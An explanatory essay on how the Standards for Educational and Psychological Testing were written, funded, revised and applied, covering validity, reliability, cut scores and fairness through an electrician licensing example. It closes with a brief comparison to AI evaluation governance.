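# How professional testing standards were built and enforced, and what AI evaluation governance can borrow

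## What a professional testing standard is

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is a book of professional rules for building tests, giving them and interpreting their scores. The American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publish it. The first version came out in 1954, and the associations have revised it several times since. The rules cover school and college admissions tests, hiring tests, psychological assessments and the exams people must pass to enter a licensed occupation.

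In a 2019 court filing, *Statement of Material Facts*, AERA, APA and NCME told a federal judge that no mechanism exists to make anyone who builds or uses a test comply with the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which they sponsor. Even so, judges have cited the Standards when ruling on the proper use of tests, so an employer whose test falls short could lose a lawsuit. The US Department of Education also wrote parts of the 1999 edition into its criteria for approving certain tests, which meant a publisher could lose approval for a test that didn't meet them.

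The organizations had a reason to stress how little legal power the text had. They were suing Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that copies standards cited in federal regulations and posts them online, and a purely professional document is easier to keep under copyright than one that is part of the law. Their statement about enforcement is still accurate, because none of the three can fine a publisher or pull a test off the market.

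### The basic terms in one licensing exam

Suppose a state requires electricians to pass an exam before they can work, and its licensing board hires a company to write the exam. The company is the test developer. The board is the test user, since it chose the exam and acts on the scores. NCME's *Code of Fair Testing Practices*, a shorter guide intended to be consistent with the Standards, has separate advice for developers and users, but one body can hold both roles. A state education agency, for example, may need both sets of advice because it commissions a test, sets the policies that control its development and then makes decisions based on the results.

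The exam counts as a test because it is standardized. Every candidate works under the same directions and conditions, and graders follow the same scoring procedure. A teacher's homemade quiz and a foreman's general impression of an apprentice fall outside the Standards.

A construct is the ability or trait that a test's developer sets out to measure. The construct the board wants to know about is the knowledge and skill to wire a building safely, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." That assumption can fail in two ways named in NCME's *Assessment Glossary*. The exam has construct underrepresentation if its questions leave out grounding and fault protection. It has construct-irrelevant variance if part of the spread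 in scores comes from reading ability, as when the questions are in such dense English that a skilled electrician who learned the trade in Spanish fails.

Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of test scores, so the same exam can be valid for one purpose but not for another. The licensing exam might support the conclusion that a person can work safely but provide no evidence about who would make a good foreman. Under the 1999 edition, which the California State Personnel Board summarized in 2003 for its manual on state hiring, a contractor who promoted people on their licensing scores would have to justify that new use, with new evidence if necessary.

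Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements. A candidate who scores 74 on Monday might have scored 70 or 77 on Thursday, with different questions or less sleep. Classical test theory treats the observed score as the sum of a true score, which no one can observe, and a random error. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that error. High reliability does not establish validity. The exam in dense English may rank candidates in nearly the same order every time, but partly by how well they read.

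A cut score is the score at which the decision changes. The glossary of the Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation, an association of licensing regulators, describes one common way to set it, the modified Angoff method (CLEAR, 2014). A group of experts in the occupation estimate, for each exam question, the chance that a minimally competent newcomer would answer correctly. These chances add up to the newcomer's expected score, which becomes the pass mark. If the experts put 40 questions at 0.9, another 40 at 0.7 and the last 20 at 0.4, the expected score is 36 + 28 + 8, and the pass mark is 72 out of 100. The pass mark therefore depends on the experts' judgment about competence. The 1999 edition has a specific rule against adjusting the mark to control how many people pass, which includes raising it to keep competitors out of the trade.

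Measurement error causes some candidates to pass or fail wrongly. On an electrician licensing exam, passing an unsafe candidate is a false positive, and failing a competent one is a false negative. Raising the cut score reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

### Standards, guidelines, regulations and proof

A professional standard is a profession's written statement of what competent practice involves. For example, the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* requires clear documentation of the reasons and procedures behind a cut score, or pass mark. A licensing board that picked its pass mark by guesswork and kept no record would depart from that standard. The departure alone would bring no penalty because, as the California State Personnel Board reminded its readers, the Standards "are not in and of themselves legislation or law."

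A guideline is usually a recommendation that leaves more to the reader's discretion than a standard does. But these labels are not reliable. Federal agencies, for example, issued the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to set out how they would judge employers' tests.

A regulation is legally binding. An agency issues it under authority from a legislature, and someone who breaks it can lose money, a permit or an approval. A private standard can become part of a regulation through incorporation by reference, in which an agency cites an outside document instead of writing its own requirements. The cited standard then has the force of law, according to Public Citizen's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*, an account by an advocacy group that filed a brief in that dispute. The Department of Education cited parts of the 1999 edition this way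 in its rules on which tests could qualify a student without a high school diploma for federal aid, and again in its rules on which tests could measure results in federally funded adult education. Those parts gained legal force for the purposes of those rules, but the citations did not bind developers of tests that the rules did not cover.

A court's standard of proof is unlike any of these standards. It sets how convinced a judge or jury must be before one side wins. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If a rejected electrician sued over the undocumented pass mark, an expert witness could cite the Standards as evidence of sound practice, and the judge would weigh that with the other evidence. Whether the board had followed the Standards would not by itself decide the case.

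### The three sponsoring organizations

AERA is the national scientific society for research on education, and APA is the largest organization of psychologists in the United States. Only a small share of either organization's members make a career in testing. NCME is the small, specialist body for people who construct, study and use standardized tests. When NCME surveyed its whole membership in 2023 about the next revision, it sent invitations to roughly 1,700 email addresses and received usable comments from 69 people (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*).

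The three organizations appoint a Joint Committee of volunteer experts for each edition. The committee writes for test publishers, school counselors, employment supervisors, clinicians and anyone else who selects a test or acts on its scores. Many of these people have never joined any of the three organizations, which is one reason membership rules alone could not secure compliance.

### Why standards appeared in the 1950s

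Testing had been growing in the United States for more than a generation before anyone wrote joint standards for it. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, identify the army testing program of the First World War as a major impetus for that growth. They date resistance to testing from the 1920s and link it to the field's early ties to eugenics. In late 1939 *Time* put the number of standardized tests at more than 4,000, on subjects from intelligence and character to radicalism and "tea-table form."

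Commercial publishers sold most of the tests. Oscar Buros, an education professor at Rutgers University, distrusted developers' claims for their products and suspected, before seeing any reviews, that about nine tests in ten were unreliable. He recruited 133 experts to judge them and published the results as *The 1938 Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which reviewed more than 200 tests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Buros, Oscar Krisen (1905–1978)*. The experts approved of some tests, but one reviewer doubted that many high school students would have the courage to answer honestly when a personality test asked whether their school resembled a prison. Publishers who saw advance copies appealed to Buros "in the name of common decency" to stop the presses, according to a 1939 newspaper article that appears in Buros Center for Testing's *About Oscar Buros*. Some of them then broke off relations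 with him.

Buros published reviews for about forty years, and they became one of the profession's few ways to pressure publishers. But each review covered only one finished test, and publishers and reviewers still had no agreed list of the evidence a test manual should contain.

The Second World War brought another expansion in testing. Schools, hospitals, prisons and businesses bought psychological tests, often for staff with little training in psychology, and libraries lent out copies with the scoring guides. APA was drafting its first code of ethics at the time, and the drafters kept meeting questions they could not settle as matters of ethics, such as whether it was misconduct to misuse a test unknowingly. In 1950 APA set up a separate committee to write technical standards for evaluating tests and for the contents of test manuals. Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois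 who was still early in his career, chaired it. Cronbach and Meehl, another member, later described the committee's task as specifying what qualities developers should investigate before they publish a test.

An early draft criticized existing tests by name, including the *Study of Values*, a questionnaire by Gordon Allport, a Harvard professor and former APA president. The committee objected that the developers had defined six values at length but had given no evidence that the questions measured them. A person could score high on the love of truth simply by endorsing clear thinking in principle. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) examined the clash that followed. Allport sent Cronbach an angry letter, and the passage disappeared from later drafts. The committee's criticism of a classification test for Ohio prisoners stayed in. The test's developer, who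 had no such position in APA, saw it only after publication.

Cronbach also learned that test publishers resented having their ethics questioned. They accepted much the same material more readily once the committee dropped the word "ethics" and presented its requirements as a consensus of technical judgment. Allport also complained that calling some requirements "essential" implied sanctions. The committee kept the label but attached no sanctions to it.

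There was a respectable argument for this restraint. As early as 1906, an APA committee on measurement declined to fix the form of tests because it thought the field was too young and researchers should try many variants first. The 1954 text likewise warned that premature standardization could stifle growth. But some of the people who pressed hardest for a softer document had tests that a stricter one might have condemned, so scientific caution alone does not explain the lack of enforcement.

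APA published the result in 1954 as *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques*. AERA and the forerunner of NCME published a companion on achievement tests in 1955. The official *History of the Standards* lists joint editions from 1966 on. The 1954 document introduced the term construct validity, which the committee first worked out for inkblot tests and similar techniques, where there is no outside measure to check a score against. Cronbach and Meehl were already calling the concept the committee's chief innovation in 1955, although Zahner and colleagues credit the 1974 edition with first addressing it.

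### The comparison with AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it misleads its operators. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when asked once without tools may complete it with a search tool and ten attempts, so a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did too little to bring out its ability. People who test humans face a version of this problem, and NCME's glossary has entries for a test taker's effort and for "fake bad," which means exaggerating symptoms to appear impaired.

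The two fields are worth comparing because people use their scores to make similar decisions. A licensing board relies on an imperfect exam to decide who may wire houses, and an AI company or a government may rely on an imperfect evaluation to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In either case, an undeserved pass can injure people who had no part in the test. The evidence also tends to come from an interested party. A test publisher supplies the studies meant to show that its own test works. An AI developer often has an even larger role, since it may build the model being tested, choose the evaluation, do the elicitation and report the score.

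The electrician is a person with rights and the AI model is a product, and this difference affects almost everything else. Much of the Standards exists to protect test takers, and the 1999 edition has whole chapters on fairness, disability, language background and test takers' rights. People who lost a job or a diploma over a test also had reason to sue, and their lawsuits gave judges a chance to apply the Standards. If an AI evaluation wrongly passes a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to object, and the people at risk may never learn that the evaluation was poor. However, evaluators can do things to a model that no licensing board could do to an applicant, such as giving it the same exam a thousand times.

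## How the joint standards are written, paid for and revised

Joint editions of the Standards have appeared 8 to 15 years apart. The sponsoring organizations introduced the present procedure for the 1999 edition, and Zahner and colleagues report that the 2014 revision followed essentially the same steps. The 1999 edition is unusually well documented because officials of the organizations described under oath, in the copyright lawsuit against Public.Resource.Org, how they had produced and paid for it.

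### The 1999 edition from start to finish

Work on a new edition began in 1991, when representatives of the three organizations met to discuss its principles and who might write it. They also created a Management Committee, and each organization appoints its own members. The committee handles finances and operations, including promotion and sales, but does not write the standards. It also advises the organizations on when to revise the standards and sets the priorities for the revision, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, a web page about the 2014 edition.

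The Joint Committee writes the standards. Traditionally the presidents of the three organizations, or people acting for them, met to agree on its members, but the Management Committee chose them for the 2014 edition. AERA, APA and NCME told the court in their *Plaintiffs' Statement of Material Facts* (2015) that they spread the seats across the settings where people use tests, such as admissions, hiring, licensing and clinical work. They also look for a range of technical specialties, such as equating, which means adjusting scores so that results from different versions of a test are comparable. Members of both committees are unpaid.

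The Joint Committee for the 1999 edition first met in November 1993. Sixteen months later, *Testing-Standards Review Likely To Address Technical Issues* (Olson, 1995) reported that the committee had held a conference with 118 participants and lined up 225 advisers to comment on draft sections. The advisers came from test publishers, advocacy groups, professional organizations, graduate programs and the federal government.

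Much of the early discussion was about performance assessments, in which students carry out an experiment or compile a portfolio of writing instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Schools were adopting them quickly, and the committee had to decide whether they should meet the same requirements for validity and reliability as conventional tests. It also had to give guidance on accommodations, such as extra time for a student with a disability or limited English, on which the 1985 edition offered little. Eva Baker, one of the co-chairs, told Olson that there was "a lot of controversy about what gets accommodated and where the line gets drawn." The committee expected to publish in late 1996 or early 1997 but was more than two years late.

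The Joint Committee merged some of the 1985 standards, cut or expanded others, deleted a few and wrote new ones. The Management Committee asked recognized experts to review draft chapters, mainly on technical questions and on fairness. The drafts then went out for public comment three times. According to the preface, they drew nearly 8,000 pages of comments from members of the three organizations, test publishers, trade and advocacy groups, credentialing boards, universities, and state and federal agencies. Many comments proposed wording. The Joint Committee considered the comments but kept the final say over the text, and its members wrote more than half of the book's content from scratch. The 1999 edition contained 264 standards on 194 pages, compared with 180 standards on 98 pages in 1985.

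Finally, all three organizations' governing bodies had to accept the text as best practice for their own members before the book could be published.

In the lawsuit, the organizations counted 16 committee members as authors. Thirteen had signed letters giving up any claim to the copyright, the heirs of two others had signed for them, and nobody could locate the last member or his heirs. In its own filing, Public.Resource.Org counted 17 members and called them a subset of the hundreds of people, companies and agencies that had contributed comments and text. Olson had reported 19 members in 1995, so the committee may have shrunk after that. Each side had a reason for its count, since ownership is harder to prove when there are more authors. Both descriptions help explain how the Standards were written, because hundreds of outsiders could propose changes but fewer than twenty people decided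 which ones to accept.

### Paying for revisions with book sales

Volunteer labor keeps costs down, but the organizations still pay for travel, lodging, support staff, printing and advertising. They chose to cover these costs from sales of earlier editions, and the proceeds go into an account restricted to future revisions.

Sales of the standards raise little money. The 1999 edition sold for $25.95 to $49.95 a copy and brought in slightly more than $127,000 a year on average from 2000 to 2014, excluding almost two years when Public.Resource.Org had the text online for free and sales fell. At full price, that average equals between 2,500 and 4,900 copies a year. Total revenue over the dozen or so years counted was roughly $1.5 million.

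In the *Declaration of Felice J. Levine* (2015), AERA's executive director swore that the organizations had rejected funding from government agencies, foundations and other associations with an interest in testing. She said such funding could create conflicts of interest, or the appearance of them, and that users needed to trust the text's scientific integrity. The organizations' joint statement also cited the difficulty of arranging outside funding, so principle may not have been the only reason.

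Funding revisions from sales does protect the committee from pressure by funders. A publisher that helped pay for a revision might expect gentler rules on the evidence it must collect before selling a test. A state education department that did so might want more freedom to use scores to rank schools. Because the committee takes no grants from either, neither can threaten to withdraw one. But people can also influence the text without money. Gordon Allport used his standing in the profession to get criticism of his questionnaire removed from drafts of the 1954 document, and funding from sales would not have prevented that.

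Self-funding also limits what the organizations can do, because $127,000 a year might pay for one or two employees, far too few to research disputed questions, check whether publishers comply or keep the text continuously up to date. Self-funding also gave the organizations a reason to restrict access to rules they wanted everyone in testing to follow. Until the lawsuit, they had never put the 1999 edition on a public website, and anyone who wanted to own it had to buy it, apart from a few students and professors who received free copies.

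Levine reported that sales fell 34% between the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years and blamed the free copies online. By then the edition was over a decade old, which could explain part of the decline. She also warned that without sales income the organizations would very likely stop revising the Standards, because few AERA members work in testing and the membership was unlikely to vote for higher dues to pay for revisions.

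The organizations later gave up much of that income themselves. AERA (2021) announced in March that anyone could download the 2014 and 1999 editions for free, although the printed book remained on sale. AERA did not explain in the announcement how the organizations would replace the lost sales. They still began another revision two years later, which suggests that Levine's warning was too pessimistic. But the reserve from earlier sales may be paying for this revision, in which case the funding model won't be tested until the next one.

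### Editions since 1954

The table lists the two original documents and the five joint editions. The sizes come from Zahner and colleagues, who compared the joint editions.

| Edition | Years since the last | What prompted it, or its main change | Individual standards | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (APA) | – | Test manuals followed no agreed rules on evidence | – | – |
| 1955 (AERA and NCME's forerunner) | 1 | Achievement tests needed a companion document | – | – |
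| 1966 | 11 | The three organizations combined the two documents | 148 | 40 |
| 1974 | 8 | More on bias and fairness; first mention of computer-based testing | 245 | 76 |
| 1985 | 11 | More on test development and on test takers with disabilities | 180 | 98 |
| 1999 | 14 | Performance assessments, accommodations and new federal education laws | 264 | 194 |
| 2014 | 15 | Use of scores to hold schools accountable, access for all test takers, workplace testing and technology | 240 | 230 |

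The intervals between joint editions have grown from 8 years to 15, and the book has become almost six times as long. Part of the added length is explanation. For instance, the 1999 committee gave each chapter a fuller background section.

Later committees also stopped ranking requirements, a practice Allport had objected to. The 1966 and 1974 editions labeled each standard "essential," "very desirable" or "desirable." The 1985 edition replaced these labels with "primary," "secondary" and "conditional." The 1999 and 2014 editions have no ranking, so readers have to judge which standards matter most for a particular test.

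### The revision now under way

The current revision began in 2023 with surveys of the three organizations' members. NCME emailed its questionnaire in January and closed it on March 1. Of the 128 people who responded, 59 answered only the questions about themselves, which left 69 usable responses and a response rate of 4%. More than three quarters of these respondents had worked with tests for over ten years, 39% worked in industry, and a third in higher education.

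Twenty-four comments asked for guidance on artificial intelligence and automation, including rules for using AI to write questions, assemble tests, supervise online exams and score written answers. Respondents worried about bias and about developers who might put efficiency ahead of validity. One proposed a separate section on AI, while another preferred to cover it in existing chapters. Another wanted a minimum level of transparency about automated scoring, even from companies that regard their methods as trade secrets. The 2014 committee had already recognized the conflict between keeping algorithms proprietary and letting test users evaluate them. None of the comments addressed the testing of AI systems themselves.

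With so few responses, the survey is better evidence of which problems specialists have noticed than of how many share a view. It also missed whole areas of testing. For example, nobody suggested revising the chapter on psychological assessment, probably because the clinicians who rely on it are more likely to belong to APA. Respondents also disagreed about diversity, equity and inclusion, which drew 51 comments, more than any other subject. Many wanted the committee to address it throughout the book, but others thought the existing text was adequate, and one told the committee to "stick to science."

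In December 2023 the Management Committee asked for nominations to a new Joint Committee. Its call, AERA's *Standards Management Committee Seeks Nominations for the Co-Chairs and Members* (2023), listed the main themes from the member surveys, including AI, fairness, the misuse of scores and how often the Standards should be revised. The following June, AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) reported nearly 200 nominations for what became 16 seats. The co-chairs are Andres De Los Reyes of the University of Maryland and Ye Tong, a senior vice president at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops exams for doctors.

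Ten of the 16 members, including De Los Reyes, came from universities, and most of the other six work for organizations that build, run or evaluate tests. Two of those six are from edCount and ACS Ventures, firms that advertise test design and evaluation services in the program of NCME's 2026 conference, *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026). The organizations behind the standards may refuse money from the testing industry, but they depend on its employees for expertise, so some of the people writing the rules will have to follow them at work. These members know what a testing program can realistically do, but they also have a professional interest in keeping the requirements manageable.

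The committee received its formal instructions on August 21, 2024, according to AERA's *Research and Science Policy Forum* (2025). It held two sessions at AERA's annual meeting in Denver in April 2025, mostly to hear from members. It held three more in Los Angeles on April 10 and 11, 2026, one for each part of the book. The session on operations covered test development, administration, scoring and documentation, and the session on applications covered areas such as workplace and educational testing. AERA and NCME advertised both as chances to learn about "major changes" to the relevant chapters.

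NCME's *President's Message* (2026) said in June 2026 that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall, and the August message still included standards revision in NCME's current work. A public draft would not necessarily mean that a new edition is close. The committee for the 1999 edition hoped to have draft sections ready for public review in 1995, four years before the book came out.

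### Speed, access and consensus

One respondent to the NCME survey complained that waiting "10–15 years for a total overhaul is too long." There is good evidence for this. By 1995 schools were already using performance assessments that the 1985 edition had not anticipated, and had to wait four more years for new rules. When the 2014 edition appeared, Education Week's *Assessment News in Brief* (2014) described its provisions on students with special needs as "long-needed." The requests for guidance on AI are also becoming dated, since NCME's survey closed two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, which several generations of models have since surpassed.

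The process is also hard for outsiders to enter. Nominees for the current Joint Committee had to belong to or be affiliated with one of the three organizations. Two respondents to the survey said the chapter on validity mainly reflects the views of the assessment industry, and others asked for more reviewers from abroad and from fields such as medical education. Outsiders can comment on drafts, but by then the committee has chosen the structure and most of the content. A parent or job applicant would also need the time and technical knowledge to comment on a book of more than 200 pages.

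The case for broad consensus is that the organizations cannot force anyone to follow the standards, so they depend on publishers, psychologists and school officials to accept the text as a fair account of good practice. Three rounds of comment help secure that agreement. They also make it harder for a company to argue later that a requirement is eccentric or impossible to meet, since it had a chance to object. A small group could write faster, but a judge or an agency would have less reason to treat its document as the view of the profession.

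However, consensus explains only part of the delay. The next Joint Committee did not meet until eight years after the 1985 edition, about ten years after the 1999 edition and ten years after the 2014 edition. Once a committee met, it took five or six years to produce a book. The organizations could therefore save more time by starting sooner than by cutting the comment rounds. A standing committee could revise one chapter at a time and still send every change out for comment, much as the survey respondent who objected to the long wait proposed.

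A standing committee would need steady funding, whereas the organizations have relied on occasional sales of a complete new book. Frequent amendments could also leave people unsure which version applies to them. This already happens even with long gaps between editions. AERA resumed selling the 1999 edition in 2015, a year after its replacement came out, partly for professionals who believed that others might still hold them to the older text.

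## What the standards require of a test

The central requirement of the 2014 edition, which is still current, is Standard 1.0. Under it, anyone who offers a test should state each intended interpretation of its scores for a specified use and supply evidence for that interpretation. AERA, APA and NCME therefore call it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming an interpretation and a use.

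Suppose the electrician exam has a cut score of 70. The developer would be claiming that a candidate who scores 70 or more knows enough to wire a building safely, so the state can license them. This claim depends on several smaller ones, which the 2014 edition calls propositions. Safe wiring has to require certain knowledge, and the questions have to cover it. Candidates should get about the same score on another version of the exam, and their scores shouldn't depend much on how well they read dense English. Strong evidence for one proposition doesn't make up for missing evidence on another, so an exam that covers electrical safety very well could still fall short because of its language.

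The developer also has to anticipate how others will use the scores. If contractors are likely to use licensing scores to decide promotions and nobody has studied that use, the developer should warn them against it. A developer who advertises that the exam will reduce house fires needs evidence of that effect. One who says coaching makes no difference should document how much scores change with coaching.

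### Five sources of evidence for a licensing exam

The 2014 edition sorts validity evidence into five sources. A developer does not need all five for every test, but most uses require more than one.

Licensing exams depend mainly on evidence about test content, as the California State Personnel Board noted in its summary of the 1999 edition. The developer of an electricians' exam might ask working electricians and inspectors which tasks electricians perform, how often, and how dangerous a mistake would be. Experts then assign each question to a category, such as grounding or fault protection, and judge whether the whole set represents the work. The developer should report how it chose the experts, whether they judged the questions independently or discussed them first, and how far they agreed.

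Evidence about response processes shows how candidates arrive at their answers. A question on fault diagnosis is supposed to make them reason about a circuit, but some may recognize it from a preparation course. Researchers can ask candidates to explain their answers or record how long they take to respond. A candidate who answers a complicated diagnosis question in four seconds probably didn't reason through it. If the exam has a practical part, the developer should also check that examiners apply the grading criteria and ignore irrelevant details such as accent.

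The internal structure of the exam is the pattern of relationships among its questions. If the board reports a single score for electrical competence, the pattern of answers should fit a single broad ability. If it reports separate scores for theory and safety rules, the developer should show that the two are distinct and that each is reliable. Analysts also look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of similar overall ability answer a question differently depending on their group. For example, a regional slang term for a junction box might confuse Spanish-speaking electricians who do as well as everyone else on the rest of the exam. Such a difference is a reason to examine the question, but it does not always mean the question is flawed.

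A developer can also compare scores with other variables, such as the number of faults that inspectors later find in each electrician's work. This is hard for a licensing exam because people who fail cannot legally do the work, so the comparison covers only candidates who passed. The narrower range of scores usually weakens the correlation. Statisticians can adjust for this, but the developer should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. It should also check the inspection records, since some inspectors may be stricter than others. Another option is to give experienced electricians both the written exam and a hands-on wiring test. Their written scores should correlate more strongly with their wiring scores than with their vocabulary.

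The last source of evidence is the consequences of testing. If a state justifies the exam as a way to keep unsafe electricians out of the trade, evidence that the exam does this supports the claim. The exam may also have unintended effects. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) reports the criticism that licensing limits opportunities for otherwise qualified people, particularly those from underserved communities. It cites estimates that more than 1,100 occupations in the United States require a license, covering about 30% of workers, so even a small unfair barrier could affect many people.

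### From separate types of validity to one judgment

Before the 1950s, most specialists treated validity as a fixed property of a test that they could measure by comparing its scores with other measures, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. The 1954 committee divided validity into four types. Content validity was how well the questions sampled a subject, and construct validity was whether the scores reflected an unobservable trait. Predictive validity was the scores' relationship with a later outcome, such as job performance, and concurrent validity was their relationship with something measured at about the same time. The 1966 edition combined predictive and concurrent validity into criterion-related validity.

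Many people then matched one type of validity to each type of test. They expected content validity from a school achievement test, for example, and predictive correlations from a test used to select people. Shepard (2016), an education researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, credits reforms that began in the 1970s with rejecting this practice, which had allowed developers to stop too early. The developer of the electrician exam could have asked a panel to approve the list of topics and then claimed content validity. The panel would have been right about the topics even if candidates were passing or failing because of how well they read dense English.

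The 1985 edition presented validity as a unified concept, although it still grouped evidence under the three older headings. The 1999 edition replaced those headings with the five sources of evidence, which the 2014 edition kept. Under this approach, each use of the scores requires a single judgment of validity based on all the evidence.

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large nonprofit test developer, wrote the most influential statement of the unified view. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defined validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. The measurement theorist Michael Kane later turned the idea into a more practical method. A developer sets out the argument from a score to a decision, identifies the claims it depends on, and tests the weakest or most important ones.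 The 2014 edition similarly describes validation as building and evaluating arguments for and against an interpretation.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick's definition covered actions as well as interpretations, and specialists have argued ever since about whether a test's effects on people are part of its validity. Bandalos (2018) observed in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate.

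Those who want to include consequences argue that people give tests to do something with the results. In *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993), Shepard proposed that researchers ask what a test does "other than what it claims, for good or bad." Scott Marion makes a similar case in *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), published by the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit that advises states on testing. His example is school tests given several times a year, whose promoters say the results will improve teaching. Marion argues that once they make that promise, the evaluation has to include evidence about whether teaching improves.

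Critics object that this confuses what a score means with whether anyone should use it. Gregory Cizek, a professor of education at the University of North Carolina who debated Marion at NCME's 2022 conference, has argued for keeping the two questions separate. On this view, a policy that harms people may be a bad policy, but the harm does not make the scores inaccurate.

The 2014 edition takes a middle position. A harmful consequence counts against validity if it results from a flaw in what the test measures, such as a missing topic or an irrelevant skill. Suppose immigrants fail the electrician exam more often than other candidates. If unnecessarily difficult English causes the difference, the pass rates are evidence against the board's interpretation of the scores. If immigrants fail more often because fewer of them have trained in fault protection, the difference alone does not make the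 interpretation invalid, though the state might still want to pay for more training.

The edition also gives the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may accurately predict how children will do on kindergarten tasks, but the children turned away might be the ones who would benefit most from attending. The evidence would then support the claim that the test measures readiness, but not the claim that screening is best for the children. The developer is responsible for showing that the scores measure readiness, and the district has to evaluate its admissions policy.

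This division is sensible in principle, but it can leave the harder research undone. Tracing a difference in pass rates to its cause takes money and expertise, and a developer who never investigates can truthfully say that nobody has found a flaw in the exam. Standard 1.25 calls for an attempt to investigate unintended consequences, but the commentary assigns this responsibility to the people who decide whether to use the test. A small licensing board may be less able to do the research than the company that sold it the exam.

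### Measurement error near a cut score

The chapter on reliability is more mathematical. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. The rest comes from random error, so the variance of the errors is the variance of the observed scores multiplied by 1 − reliability. Taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement, or SEM:

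SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Suppose the electrician exam has an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.84. Then 1 − 0.84 is 0.16, its square root is 0.4, and the SEM is 10 × 0.4, or 4 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of observed scores fall within 1.96 SEMs of the candidate's true score, or roughly 8 points. A candidate who scores 68 therefore has a 95% band of about 60 to 76, which includes the cut score of 70. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compares such a band to the margin of error in an opinion poll.

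The board may still fail this candidate. Nothing in the 2014 edition forbids a fixed cut score, and a board that licenses people has to draw a line somewhere. But it cannot treat a 68 as proof that the person is below the required level. Someone whose true score is exactly 70 would score 68 or lower about 31% of the time. (How courts have dealt with this problem is a separate matter, and in some death penalty cases a few points on an intelligence test have been decisive.)

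The board could allow for error by lowering the cut score to 66. A candidate with a true score of 70 would then fail about 16% of the time instead of 50%, but one with a true score of 66 would pass half the time instead of 16%. The better cut score depends on whether the board is more worried about excluding competent electricians or licensing unsafe ones.

Retakes help competent candidates who had a bad day, but they also give weaker candidates more chances to pass by luck. If the cut score is 70, a candidate with a true score of 66 has about a 16% chance of passing on each attempt. Over three attempts, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between. Margolis and colleagues therefore treat retakes as a special problem for the accuracy of licensing decisions.

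A single SEM can also mislead because it is an average, and an exam may be more precise at some scores than at others. AERA, APA and NCME tell developers to report the SEM near each cut score. Developers should also estimate what percentage of candidates would get the same result, pass or fail, if they took the test again. Neither figure covers systematic errors, such as an error in the answer key that lowers the same people's scores every time.

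### Fairness

The 2014 committee combined three chapters from the 1999 edition into one on fairness, the most extensive change to any chapter, according to Buros' *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It placed the new chapter in the first part of the book, beside those on validity and reliability, and treated fairness as a basic part of validity. A test is unfair in this sense if characteristics unrelated to what it is meant to measure help or hinder some test takers. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* notes that the 2014 edition also gave developers more responsibility for fairness.

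Fairness in the electrician exam begins with its design. The developer should use plain English unless the job requires harder language, and a diverse panel should look for questions that could be difficult for irrelevant reasons. Some candidates may need different testing conditions. A recorded version of the questions would let a candidate with dyslexia show the same knowledge of wiring. But if safe work requires electricians to read wiring diagrams, a version without diagrams would measure something different, and the developer would need separate evidence for it.

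The 2014 edition treats a difference in pass rates between groups as a reason to check whether the test is flawed, but it does not require equal rates. Reliability can also differ between groups, so developers should report it for each relevant group where they have enough data. An exam could be precise for most candidates but much less precise for those working in a second language.

### Documentation and the duties of test users

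A board can check a developer's claims only if it has the evidence. The documentation should explain what the test is for, how the developer built it, how to give and score it, and which studies support its intended uses. It should describe the people in those studies, because results from volunteers who already hold a license may not apply to nervous applicants. It should also include research that contradicts the developer's claims.

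In the 2014 edition, AERA, APA and NCME say it is unacceptable to report only that a test's reliability is 0.90. Their better example adds that the figure came from giving two versions of the test on successive days to 400 tenth graders in five middle-class suburban schools in New York State. These details let a reader see that the figure may not hold for adults taking a licensing exam. They also show which kinds of error the figure covers. A coefficient based on a single sitting, for instance, does not measure how much scores change from day to day.

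Test users also have duties. The licensing board is responsible for justifying any new use of the scores and for deciding whether the developer's evidence fits its candidates and purpose. A board that trains its own examiners to grade a practical test should collect data on how consistently they grade, since the developer's figures may come from better-trained examiners. Marion complains that developers and users often blame each other for not doing a study.

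### Judgment instead of minimum scores

None of these requirements sets a minimum reliability, correlation or number of studies. The 2014 edition leaves the minimum acceptable level for any measure of reliability to professional judgment.

One reason is that reliability depends on how much the candidates' scores vary. Suppose a group of experienced workers takes the electrician exam, which has an SEM of 4, and their scores have an SD of only 5. The error variance is 16 and the total variance is 25, so reliability is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. The exam is still as precise for each person, but reliability has fallen from 0.84 to 0.36 because the candidates are more alike. Under a rule that required 0.80, the exam would be acceptable for the first group but not for the second.

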